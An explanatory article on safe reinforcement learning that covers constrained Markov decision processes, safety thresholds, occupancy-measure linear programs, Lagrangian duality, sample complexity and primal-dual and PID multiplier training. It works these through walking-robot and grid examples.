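# Safe reinforcement learning with lower bounds on safety value functions

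## Safety as a required minimum on a value function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a driving program or the controller of a power grid, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures progress on its task. Over many attempts it learns to increase its total reward. A reward based only on the task can teach dangerous habits. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car in a city whose goal is to arrive as fast as possible. The best behaviour for that goal may include driving close to other cars.

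Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected reward when reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters during learning, deployment or both. One widespread approach gives each step a safety signal, a number separate from the task reward that records how safe the step was. The agent must then earn as much task reward as it can while keeping its safety value, a summary of its future safety, at or above a fixed minimum.

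### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. A state describes everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as a robot's position and speed. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In reinforcement learning the agent does not know these probabilities and has to learn from experience. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

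A policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. The rule may involve chance. For example, the agent might turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3 in the same state.

The total reward over an episode is its return. When a task has no natural end, researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.90 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Discounting keeps the total finite. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Paternain and colleagues describe a second interpretation, in which the agent counts every reward in full but the episode may stop at random after each step.

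Because chance affects both the actions and the surroundings, the same policy earns different returns on different runs. The value function averages over them. In the definition that the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives, the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

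The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. If the policy chooses with equal probability between two actions with values 4 and 2, the value of the state is 3, and the better action has an advantage of 1 over the policy's average. Learning algorithms use such differences to determine which actions to make more likely. When starting states vary, $V^{\pi}(\rho)$ is the average of $V^{\pi}(s)$ over the distribution $\rho$ of starting states.

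### The constrained problem

All of this carries over to safety if the safety signal takes the place of the reward. Let $r$ be the task reward and $g$ the safety signal, with higher numbers for safer steps. Each policy then has a task value $V_r$ and a safety value $V_g$. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, state the general problem in this form:

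$$\text{maximise } V_r^{\pi}(\rho) \text{ over all policies } \pi, \quad \text{subject to } V_g^{\pi}(\rho) \ge b$$

The number $b$ is the safety threshold, and a policy that meets it is feasible. A Markov decision process with one or more such requirements is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Ding and colleagues scale both signals to lie between 0 and 1, so both values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. A useful threshold must fall within the same range, since every policy meets a threshold of zero and none can meet one above the maximum. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) gives each of several safety signals its own required minimum $b_i$, and a feasible policy must meet them all.

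A policy with a safety value below $b$ is infeasible, however much task reward it collects. Feasible policies are ranked by task value alone, so raising the safety value further above $b$ does not improve a policy's rank.

Much of the literature instead writes the requirement as an upper limit on harm. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) define a safety cost $c$ for each step and require that the expected total cost $V_c$ not exceed a limit $d$. Setting $g = -c$ turns this into the problem above, because the safety value is then $V_g = -V_c$, and $V_c \le d$ holds exactly when $V_g \ge -d$. Both versions therefore have the same feasible policies and the same optimal policy.

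*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tests algorithms on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25 per episode of at most 1,000 steps. In its running tasks, the cost is 1 for each step on which the robot exceeds a speed limit. With the sign of the cost changed, the safety value must be at least −25. Counting safe steps instead, with $g = 1 - c$, and requiring at least 975 of them is equivalent only if every episode has the same length. If episodes can end early, a policy could raise its count of safe steps just by lasting longer, and a policy that finished its task quickly without any violation could miss the threshold.

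Discounting needs similar care. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 500 steps ahead lowers the safety value by less than one per cent as much as an immediate collision would. Tetteh and Fleming note that the implementations they study train their value functions on discounted totals, while the evaluation sums undiscounted costs. An algorithm can therefore be judged on a different quantity from the one it controls in training.

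### Origins

Researchers studied constrained decision processes before applying them to safety. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, cites work on them from 1983 onwards, and papers in the field still cite a 1999 book by Eitan Altman for the basic theory. The publisher, Routledge, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high. One of its worked examples is the control of a single-server queue. A constraint of this kind can express any second objective, including avoiding harm.

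In 2015 García and Fernández published the first broad classification of safe reinforcement learning methods. They separated methods that change the agent's objective from methods that change only how it explores, for example through a teacher's advice. Within the first group they distinguished four criteria: the worst case, a risk-sensitive mixture of return and risk, a constraint, and a group of other criteria borrowed largely from finance. A required minimum on a value function belongs under the constraint criterion. Their typical example sets the minimum on the task return itself, for someone who has a reasonably good policy and wants to improve it by exploring without falling below a set margin. They noted that the right threshold is hard to choose and that a bound on expected return does not prevent a fatal event in the short term.

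### Three kinds of safety value

That last complaint concerns the expected total, which is only one way to reduce a long and uncertain future to a single number. Tetteh and Fleming report that most methods use it, constraining the expected cost of an episode. It has the same form as task value, so algorithms built for rewards apply to it with little change. However, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a bound on the expected total can allow violations in every episode, as long as their total stays small enough.

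Another safety value is the probability of never failing. The designer chooses a set of safe states and requires the agent to stay inside it for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure. This is stricter than requiring each step to be safe with the same probability. If each of 100 steps is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the agent has only about a 37 per cent chance of staying safe throughout.

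The probability of no failure can also be written as an expected safety return, where the return is 1 for an episode without failure and 0 for any other. This return depends on the whole episode, so the state has to record whether a failure has already happened.

Paternain and colleagues use a method that needs no such record. They score the fraction of time that the agent spends in the safe set and raise the threshold. For an episode of 100 steps and a tolerated failure chance of 5 per cent, the required fraction is 0.9995. The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most 0.05, and the chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number. This requirement is stricter than the original limit on the probability of failure. A policy that fails in 5 per cent of episodes, and spends 20 steps outside the safe set in each of them, meets the original requirement but has a safe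 fraction of only 0.99. Chen and colleagues prove that the best task value under the stricter requirement is never higher than under the original, and may be lower.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety value as the lowest safety margin the agent ever reaches, rather than a sum over time. A state's margin is zero or more if the state is acceptable and negative if it counts as a failure, so the natural threshold for the safety value is zero. For a robot among obstacles, the margin might be its distance from the nearest obstacle minus some minimum clearance. If the margins along a path are 2, 0.5, −0.1 and 3 metres, they add up to 5.4, but the path fails because the lowest is −0.1.

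*Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses the same quantity with the sign reversed, so that it measures the largest violation along a path. It does so because standard learning methods cannot directly handle a constraint that must hold at every time step, whereas an agent can learn the largest violation as a value function, which has its own recursion. Defining safety by the worst margin does not specify how to treat chance. Rao and colleagues assume an adversary who picks the most harmful disturbance at each step, so a state counts as safe only if some policy can keep the margin from going negative whatever the adversary does.

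### Where and when the threshold applies

The general problem above puts the threshold on an average over starting states, so good starts can make up for bad ones. If nine starts in ten have a safety value of 1 and the tenth has a value of 0.5, the average is 0.95. The agent then meets a threshold of 0.95 even though it is in danger on one start in ten.

The alternative is to require the minimum at every state the agent visits. This state-wise constraint protects each starting state separately, but it can be impossible to satisfy. For example, a car that begins an episode two metres from a wall at full speed has no safe action. In states where no policy can avoid a violation, *Safe Score Matching* changes the objective so that the agent minimises the worst future violation.

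A threshold may apply only to the final policy or also during training. Tetteh and Fleming evaluate only the final policy, running each trained policy for 100 fresh episodes and ignoring what happened during training. That is reasonable when training takes place in a simulator, where a crash harms no one. A robot that learns on real hardware needs to meet the threshold during training as well, and Wachi and colleagues name planetary exploration and medical treatment as fields where researchers aim for this. Meeting the threshold during training is much harder. García and Fernández argue that in high-risk surroundings an agent without outside knowledge cannot avoid every undesirable state, because random exploration has to visit such a state before the agent can learn that it is undesirable.

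### A running example and five views

The approaches can be compared on a small example. A walking robot has two routes to its goal. The short route has a 10 per cent chance of a fall and an expected task return of 10, which already accounts for falls. The detour has an expected task return of 6 and no falls. The safety return is 1 for an episode without a fall and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the safety value at the start is the probability of not falling, which is 0.90 on the short route and 1 on the detour. The safety threshold is 0.95. A policy is a choice between the routes, possibly at random.

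Researchers disagree about how to enforce safety, and there are five broad approaches. Some would search for the policy with the highest task value among those whose average safety return reaches the threshold. Others would apply the threshold to every state, because a policy that is safe on average can still be dangerous in some states. Engineers with a background in control often prefer to put a safety filter outside the learner, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. The simplest proposal is to penalise unsafe steps in the reward and train on the combined reward. A fifth group would use data to compute a confidence bound, which the true safety value exceeds with a stated probability, and accept a policy only if this bound is at or above the threshold.

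## The case for bounding the expected safety return

Supporters of the constrained Markov decision process argue that it fits the way people state requirements. The operator of a walking robot can ask that it fall on no more than one walk in twenty, and can count falls to check. Few operators could say how many points of task reward to deduct for a fall. Supporters also note that, in finite cases, a problem with a threshold on an expected total can be solved exactly and efficiently.

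### Thresholds and weights

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested the argument on behavioural requirements for video game characters. Their agent had to reach a goal in an arena while looking at a marker at least 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 per cent of the time. They first used the usual method of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward on every step that breaks a requirement. They tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times it, and trained one agent for every combination.

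When the marker was the only requirement, all seven agents met it and many also did well at the task. With lava added, only two of 49 agents met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of 343 did. Agents ignored the requirements when the penalties were small and neglected the goal when they were large.

Roy and colleagues used a coarse grid of seven values per penalty, and they accept that expert knowledge or a better search would help. Their counts therefore don't rule out good penalties for three requirements. But each added requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven, and the designer has to tune all the penalties together.

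Roy and colleagues instead give each requirement a signal that is 1 on steps where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The signal's average is the fraction of time the agent spends on the behaviour, so the designer can enter 0.9 or 0.99 directly as the threshold. An algorithm then adjusts the weights during training. The choice of signal matters because thresholds on arbitrary signals can also be hard to set. Roy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who first had to train an unconstrained agent to learn what range of costs was normal.

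With this method, thresholds made the behaviour easy to specify, but training still needed extra help. The agents solved the task under each of five requirements separately. Under all five at once, they met the requirements but never learned to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues addressed this by adding a requirement that the agent reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes. Results were best when they also applied the weight on that requirement to the main reward. The same method then handled four requirements on a larger and more realistic map, in up to 50 million training steps.

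*Position* (2025), which urges deep-learning researchers to use constraints instead of fixed penalties, attributes the difficulty of choosing penalty weights to units. A penalty weight converts between quantities that may have different units, and a weight that works for one network or task may fail on another. A threshold has the same units as the requirement, so it transfers more easily. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) argues that no simple relation connects a weight to the safety value of the resulting policy, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem.

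### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Optimizing a policy is difficult because its value depends on products of its action probabilities. For example, if a robot has to choose correctly in two successive states, and does so with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it succeeds with probability $p_1p_2$. These products make the problem non-convex, so a search that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

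The obstacle disappears if we describe a policy by how it divides its time. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ assigns to each state $s$ and action $a$ the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking $a$ in $s$:

$$\nu^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P^{\pi}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent spends its first step in state A and every later step in state B, with one action available in each. The share of A is then 0.1 and the share of B is 0.9.

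Every value is linear in these shares. The expected safety signal at step $t$ is the sum, over all states and actions, of the probability of each pair at that step times its signal $g(s,a)$. Discounting these sums, adding them over all steps and changing the order of addition gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,V_g^{\pi}(\rho) = \sum_{s,a}\nu^{\pi}(s,a)\,g(s,a)$$

If the signal is 0.5 in A and 1 in B, the right-hand side is $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.95$, and the safety value is 9.5. The same formula holds for the task value, with $r$ in place of $g$.

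The designer can now search over shares $x(s,a)$ instead of policies. The shares must be non-negative, and they must balance in every state:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\rho(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}x(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a')$$

In words, the time the agent spends in $s$ equals the share from episodes that start there plus the share that flows in from the states before it. Any non-negative numbers that balance in this way are the occupancy measure of some policy. The constrained problem therefore becomes

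$$\text{maximise } \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,g(s,a) \ge (1-\gamma)\,b$$

together with the balance equations and $x(s,a) \ge 0$. This is a linear program, since the objective and all the conditions are linear in $x$. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Each further threshold adds just one more inequality. The solution also gives the policy: in state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$.

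*Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (Altman, 1994) extended this theory to problems with countably infinite states and actions and developed finite approximations for them. The linear program requires the transition probabilities and has a separate variable for each state and action, so it can't be used for a robot that learns from camera images. Algorithms for such robots still build on the same theory.

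### Memory does not help, but chance can

Letting an agent use its history, for example to take more risks after a run of safe steps, cannot raise the best achievable value. Csaba Szepesvári (2020) explains why in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Any policy, including one that depends on history, has an occupancy measure $\nu$. We can use it to define a new policy that depends only on the current state and takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')$. Under both policies, the shares of time in each state satisfy the same balance equations. Those equations have only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same task value and safety value.

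A policy is stationary if its action probabilities depend only on the current state. The best stationary policy is as good as the best policy of any kind, though the proof assumes that the task reward and the safety signal share a discount factor.

Stationary policies may still need to randomise, as the robot with two routes does. If it takes the short route (return 10, safety value 0.90) with probability $q$ and otherwise the detour (return 6, safety value 1), its two values are

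$$V_r = 10q + 6(1-q) = 6 + 4q, \qquad V_g = 0.9q + (1-q) = 1 - 0.1q$$

The safety value is at least 0.95 only if $q$ is at most 0.5. Since the task value rises with $q$, the best policy takes the short route half the time. It has a task value of 8 and a safety value of exactly 0.95. A robot that always had to take the same route could only take the detour, for a task value of 6. The mixed policy gains the extra 2 by using the full 5 per cent chance of falling that the bound permits, and all of its falls happen on the short route.

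Randomising policies have another unusual property, which Szepesvári illustrates with two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay or move right, and an agent on the right always stays there. The task reward is 1 for moving right or staying on the right, and 0 for staying on the left. The safety signal is 1 for staying on the right, 0 for staying on the left and −1 for the move. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts, and the safety threshold is 0. If the agent starts on the left with probability $\beta$ and stays there with probability $p$, its values are

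$$V_r = \beta(1-p) + (1-\beta), \qquad V_g = -\beta(1-p) + (1-\beta)$$

The task value falls as $p$ rises, so the best choice is the smallest $p$ that keeps $V_g$ at 0 or above. When $\beta$ is at most 0.5, the agent can always move. When $\beta$ is larger, the best probability of staying is

$$p^* = \frac{2\beta-1}{\beta}$$

This is one third for $\beta = 0.6$ and three quarters for $\beta = 0.8$. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a single policy is optimal for every distribution of starting states, but here what the agent should do on the left depends on how often episodes start on the right, because the safety return from those episodes offsets the safety return lost by the agent's moves on the left.

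The guarantee holds only for the distribution of starting states that the designer assumed. If the designer computes the best policy for $\beta = 0.6$ but uses it where $\beta$ is 0.8, the policy's safety value is about −0.33, well below the threshold.

The agent needs little randomness. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's 1999 book that if some policy can meet all $n$ thresholds in a finite problem, there is an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states. With one threshold, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, such as the fork between the robot's two routes.

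### The difficulty of ruling out chance

Many designers would still prefer a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Szepesvári notes that random choices raise questions of accountability and are hard to explain to the people they affect. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

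Requiring a deterministic policy can make the problem much harder to solve. Even finding one that meets the thresholds is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Szepesvári's proof uses the classic hard problem of deciding whether a network of one-way streets has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once.

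To turn this into a decision problem, treat each junction as a state and each street out of it as an action. Choose one junction as the start, and give a signal of 1 for each departure from it and 0 for every other step. A deterministic agent on a round trip through all $N$ junctions returns to the start every $N$ steps, so its value is

$$1 + \gamma^N + \gamma^{2N} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^N}$$

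An agent on a shorter loop returns sooner and has a higher value, while one that never returns has a value of 1. A deterministic policy therefore has exactly the value above if and only if it follows a full round trip. Two thresholds, one on the signal and one on its negative, can enforce that exact value. Any method that could always find a feasible deterministic policy would then solve the street problem. The argument fails for randomised policies because they can reach the same value by mixing shorter loops with routes that never return.

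Finding a feasible deterministic policy is easy when there is only one threshold. The designer ignores the task, maximises the safety value as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and checks whether the result reaches the threshold. McMahan (2025) notes in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that finding the best feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one threshold.

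Approximate solutions are easier to compute. McMahan's 2024 paper contains a polynomial-time algorithm for problems with one threshold. It finds a feasible deterministic policy whose task value is as close to the best as the designer wants, which settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. His 2025 paper covers any fixed number of thresholds. The resulting policy earns at least the best feasible task value but may miss each threshold by a small chosen amount. A designer who insists on predictable behaviour can therefore have it by accepting either a slightly lower task value or small misses on the thresholds.

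These results also strengthen the case for bounding expected totals. McMahan reports that the other constraint types he considers, such as a limit on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a budget, remain NP-hard even when policies may randomise. The probability of never falling avoids this difficulty because it can be written as an expected return. This requires recording whether a fall has occurred, which at most doubles the number of states.

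### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

When a problem is too large for the linear program, most methods start from the Lagrangian, which folds the requirement into the objective with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi}(\rho) + \lambda\left(V_g^{\pi}(\rho) - b\right)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda b$ is constant, so maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r + \lambda g$. Any standard algorithm applies.

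A feasible policy has $V_g \ge b$, so for any $\lambda \ge 0$ its Lagrangian is at least its task value. The maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible task value. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest upper bound.

For the walking robot, the Lagrangian of the short route is $10 - 0.05\lambda$ and that of the detour is $6 + 0.05\lambda$. With $\lambda = 20$ these are 9 and 7, so no feasible policy can earn more than 9. With $\lambda = 60$ they are 7 and 9, which gives the same bound. The bound is lowest at $\lambda = 40$, where both are 8, exactly what the best policy earns. Every mix of the two routes then has the same weighted reward, so maximizing that reward alone doesn't lead the robot to mix them equally.

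The multiplier can be read as the task value lost per unit increase in the threshold. For thresholds $b$ between 0.90 and 1, the robot's best task value is $6 + 40(1-b)$, so raising the threshold by 0.01 lowers that value by 0.4.

The multiplier depends on details unrelated to how safe the robot should be. If the designer doubled every task reward, the multiplier would become 80. If the detour were worth 8 instead of 6, it would become 20. In both cases the threshold would stay at 0.95 and the robot would still take the short route half the time. Supporters of thresholds have this stability in mind when they object to choosing weights by hand.

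### Why the duality gap is zero

In the route example, the lowest upper bound equals the best feasible task value. The difference between the two is the duality gap, which is often positive in non-convex problems. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning if the task reward and safety signals are bounded and some policy strictly exceeds every safety threshold. The second condition is called strict feasibility, or Slater's condition. The robot's problem is strictly feasible because the detour has a safety value of 1, above the threshold of 0.95, but it would not be if the threshold were 1.

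The proof concerns how the best task value changes with the threshold. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two thresholds gives the occupancy measure of some policy. Because values are linear in occupancy measures, that policy meets the average of the two thresholds and has the average of the two task values. The best policy for the average threshold must do at least as well.

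The graph of best task value against threshold is therefore concave, meaning that it never dips below the line segment joining any two of its points. This allows a straight line to touch the graph at the designer's threshold without passing below it anywhere, and the multiplier is the steepness of that line. Strict feasibility keeps the threshold away from the edge of the feasible range, where the line might have to be vertical.

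The result depends on letting the robot choose its route at random. If it had to pick a single route, its best task value would be 10 for thresholds up to 0.90 and 6 for higher ones. The graph would drop suddenly after 0.90, and no straight line could touch it at 0.95 without cutting through it. The lowest upper bound at 0.95 would still be 8, but the best feasible task value would be 6, leaving a gap of 2.

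A zero duality gap reduces a search over all policies to a search over one multiplier for each requirement. The upper bound is a convex function of the multipliers, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Each step of the search requires solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which may be hard. Paternain and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed error of the best policy for each choice of multipliers.

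They also extend the result to policies with a limited number of parameters, such as neural networks. Suppose the network can copy any policy so closely that, in every state, its action probabilities differ from the original's by at most $\epsilon$ in total. The optimum of the network's dual problem then lies below the best feasible task value by at most

$$\left(B_0 + \lambda_{\epsilon} B\right)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

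where $B_0$ and $B$ are bounds on the size of the task reward and the safety signal, and $\lambda_{\epsilon}$ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter threshold (with several requirements, the multipliers are added). Suppose both bounds are 1, the multiplier is 40, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. The possible loss is then 4.1, on a scale where task values can reach 100. Long horizons and expensive constraints both make the guarantee weaker.

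Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on a small grid with two bridges between the start and the goal. The shorter path crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent was required to avoid with 99 per cent probability. When they solved the inner learning problem exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. With one approximate learning step per update, the gap shrank more slowly, but in both cases the agent learned to use the safe bridge. When they made the policy coarser by grouping grid squares, the gap grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent failed to learn the task.

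They also acknowledge that the condition on $\epsilon$ may not hold in practice. The networks that researchers commonly use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so these networks can't represent every possible mixture of actions.

### How much data a guarantee needs

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data an agent needs when a simulator can supply a random next state for any chosen state and action. They ask for a policy with a task value within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the policy may also miss the safety threshold by up to $\varepsilon$, the number of samples is

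$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

If it may not miss the threshold at all, the number is

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the amount by which the safest policy exceeds the threshold, which is 0.05 for the walking robot. The notation $\tilde{O}$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. Both guarantees hold with high probability. Vaswani and colleagues call the no-violation requirement "strict feasibility", which is different from Slater's condition.

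If small violations are allowed, the agent needs almost the same amount of data as it would with no constraint. Forbidding violations multiplies that amount by $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ is the margin by which the safest policy exceeds the threshold. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent needs about 100 times as much data if the margin is 10, and about 10,000 times as much if it is 1. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

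The extra factor arises because the algorithm must aim for a slightly higher safety threshold to be sure of meeting the true one despite errors in its estimates. Raising the threshold by $\Delta$ lowers the task value by about $\lambda\Delta$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ can be as large as about $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, the algorithm must keep $\Delta$ below about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$ and estimate the safety value to that precision. Substituting this smaller error for $\varepsilon$ in the first formula gives the second.

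The same pattern holds in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies learning without a simulator, where the agent learns only from the episodes it runs. For episodes of $H$ steps, the agent needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if small violations are allowed and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ if the final policy must have none. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the same factor of $1/\zeta^2$ for problems where returns are long-run averages per step. For problems with several thresholds, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* defines $\zeta$ as the smallest margin across the constraints, under the policy that makes this smallest margin as large as possible.

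The guarantee takes many samples when a designer requires both no violations and a task value very close to the best. A designer who can accept a lower task value needs fewer. For the walking robot, aiming for a safety value of 0.96 with an error tolerance of 0.01 still guarantees 0.95, but lowers the best task value from 8 to 7.6. The sample counts for the discounted and episodic problems apply to finite numbers of states and actions, and they grow in proportion to both. A robot with cameras and continuous joint angles has far too many states for such a count to be useful, so its designers have to rely on approximate training methods.

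## How training algorithms enforce the bound

A robot that learns with a neural network approaches the best feasible policy through thousands of small updates, and many of the intermediate policies may be unsafe. Some training algorithms guarantee only that the final policy is close to feasible. Others also aim to keep every intermediate policy feasible, which matters when the robot learns on real hardware.

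### Raising and lowering the multiplier

The most common approach is primal-dual training, which alternates two updates. The agent improves its policy $\pi_k$ on the weighted reward $r + \lambda_k g$ from the Lagrangian. The multiplier then changes according to how far the policy's safety value is from the threshold:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\left(b - V_g^{\pi_k}(\rho)\right)\right\}$$

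The multiplier rises while the policy's safety value is below the threshold and falls while it is above, and the step size $\eta$ controls how fast it changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violations and notes that adding it to a standard algorithm takes only small changes to the code.

Suppose the walking robot starts with $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = 1$, and finds the best route for the current multiplier before each update. The short route has the higher weighted reward while $\lambda$ is below 40. Its safety value of 0.90 is 0.05 below the threshold, so the multiplier rises by 0.05 per update and reaches 40 after 800 updates. The robot then alternates between the two routes. An update on the short route raises the multiplier to 40.05, which makes the detour the better choice, and an update on the detour lowers the multiplier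 back to 40.

No single policy in this sequence is the one the designer wants. Half of the later policies have a safety value of 0.90, and the other half have a value of 1, which is safer than necessary. Their average is 0.95, but the first 800 policies lower the overall average. If the multiplier starts at zero, the average shortfall over $T$ updates is at most $\lambda_T/(\eta T)$, because the multiplier adds up every shortfall. For the robot, this limit is 0.01 after 4,000 updates, and it shrinks towards zero as training continues.

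The usual guarantee for primal-dual training therefore covers a mixture, in which the agent draws one of the stored policies at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing every policy takes a lot of memory and that any one of them may violate the constraint badly. A robot that draws a new policy before each walk would keep its overall chance of falling within the bound. If its designer instead draws one policy and installs it permanently, the robot may take the risky short route on every walk.

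Nothing guarantees that the agent will meet the constraint during training. A high starting multiplier gives early protection, but in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found that simulated point robots trained with a starting value of 1,000 met the constraint but could lose much of their task return. They also argue that the protection may not last, because the multiplier can rise too slowly when an agent learns a new behaviour that requires a higher one. A simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th iteration, and then violated the constraint.

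### Damping the oscillation

Practical algorithms don't solve for the best policy before each multiplier update. They change the policy gradually, but this alone does not stop the oscillation. Let $q$ again be the probability that the robot takes the short route. If the robot follows the slope of the Lagrangian, $q$ changes at the rate $4 - 0.1\lambda$, while the multiplier changes at the rate of the shortfall, $0.1q - 0.05$. Combining the two gives

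$$\frac{d^2q}{dt^2} = -0.01\,(q - 0.5)$$

This equation describes a weight on a spring without friction, so the robot's policy swings back and forth around the correct mix and never settles.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the problem in terms of control engineering. The standard multiplier is an integral controller, which responds to the accumulated error. It keeps rising until the shortfall is gone, so it peaks too late and pushes the policy further towards safety than necessary. The multiplier lags the violation by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of badly tuned integral controllers.

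Their remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. With $\Delta_k = b - V_g^{\pi_k}(\rho)$ for the current shortfall, the rule is

$$I_k = \max\{0,\ I_{k-1} + \Delta_k\}, \qquad D_k = \max\{0,\ V_g^{\pi_{k-1}}(\rho) - V_g^{\pi_k}(\rho)\}$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ K_P\Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D D_k\}$$

The proportional term responds to the current shortfall. In the robot's equation it adds $-0.01K_P\,dq/dt$ to the right-hand side, which acts as friction and makes the swings die out. The derivative term raises the multiplier when safety is getting worse, even if the policy is still above the threshold. The integral term is still needed to remove any lasting shortfall. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the ordinary method.

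Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The ordinary method oscillated or overshot in most of them. Adding a proportional term damped the swings while keeping the multiplier fairly steady, and made the result less sensitive to the choice of $K_I$. Making the integral term faster also removed the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the agents earned less task reward.

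They also rescaled the safety gradient to the same size as the reward gradient, because the multiplier depends on the scale of the task reward and a controller tuned for one scale is too slow or too fast for another. This made training almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

Experiments and an analysis of idealised, continuous updates support PID control. Neither establishes a limit on how far an intermediate policy can fall below the threshold.

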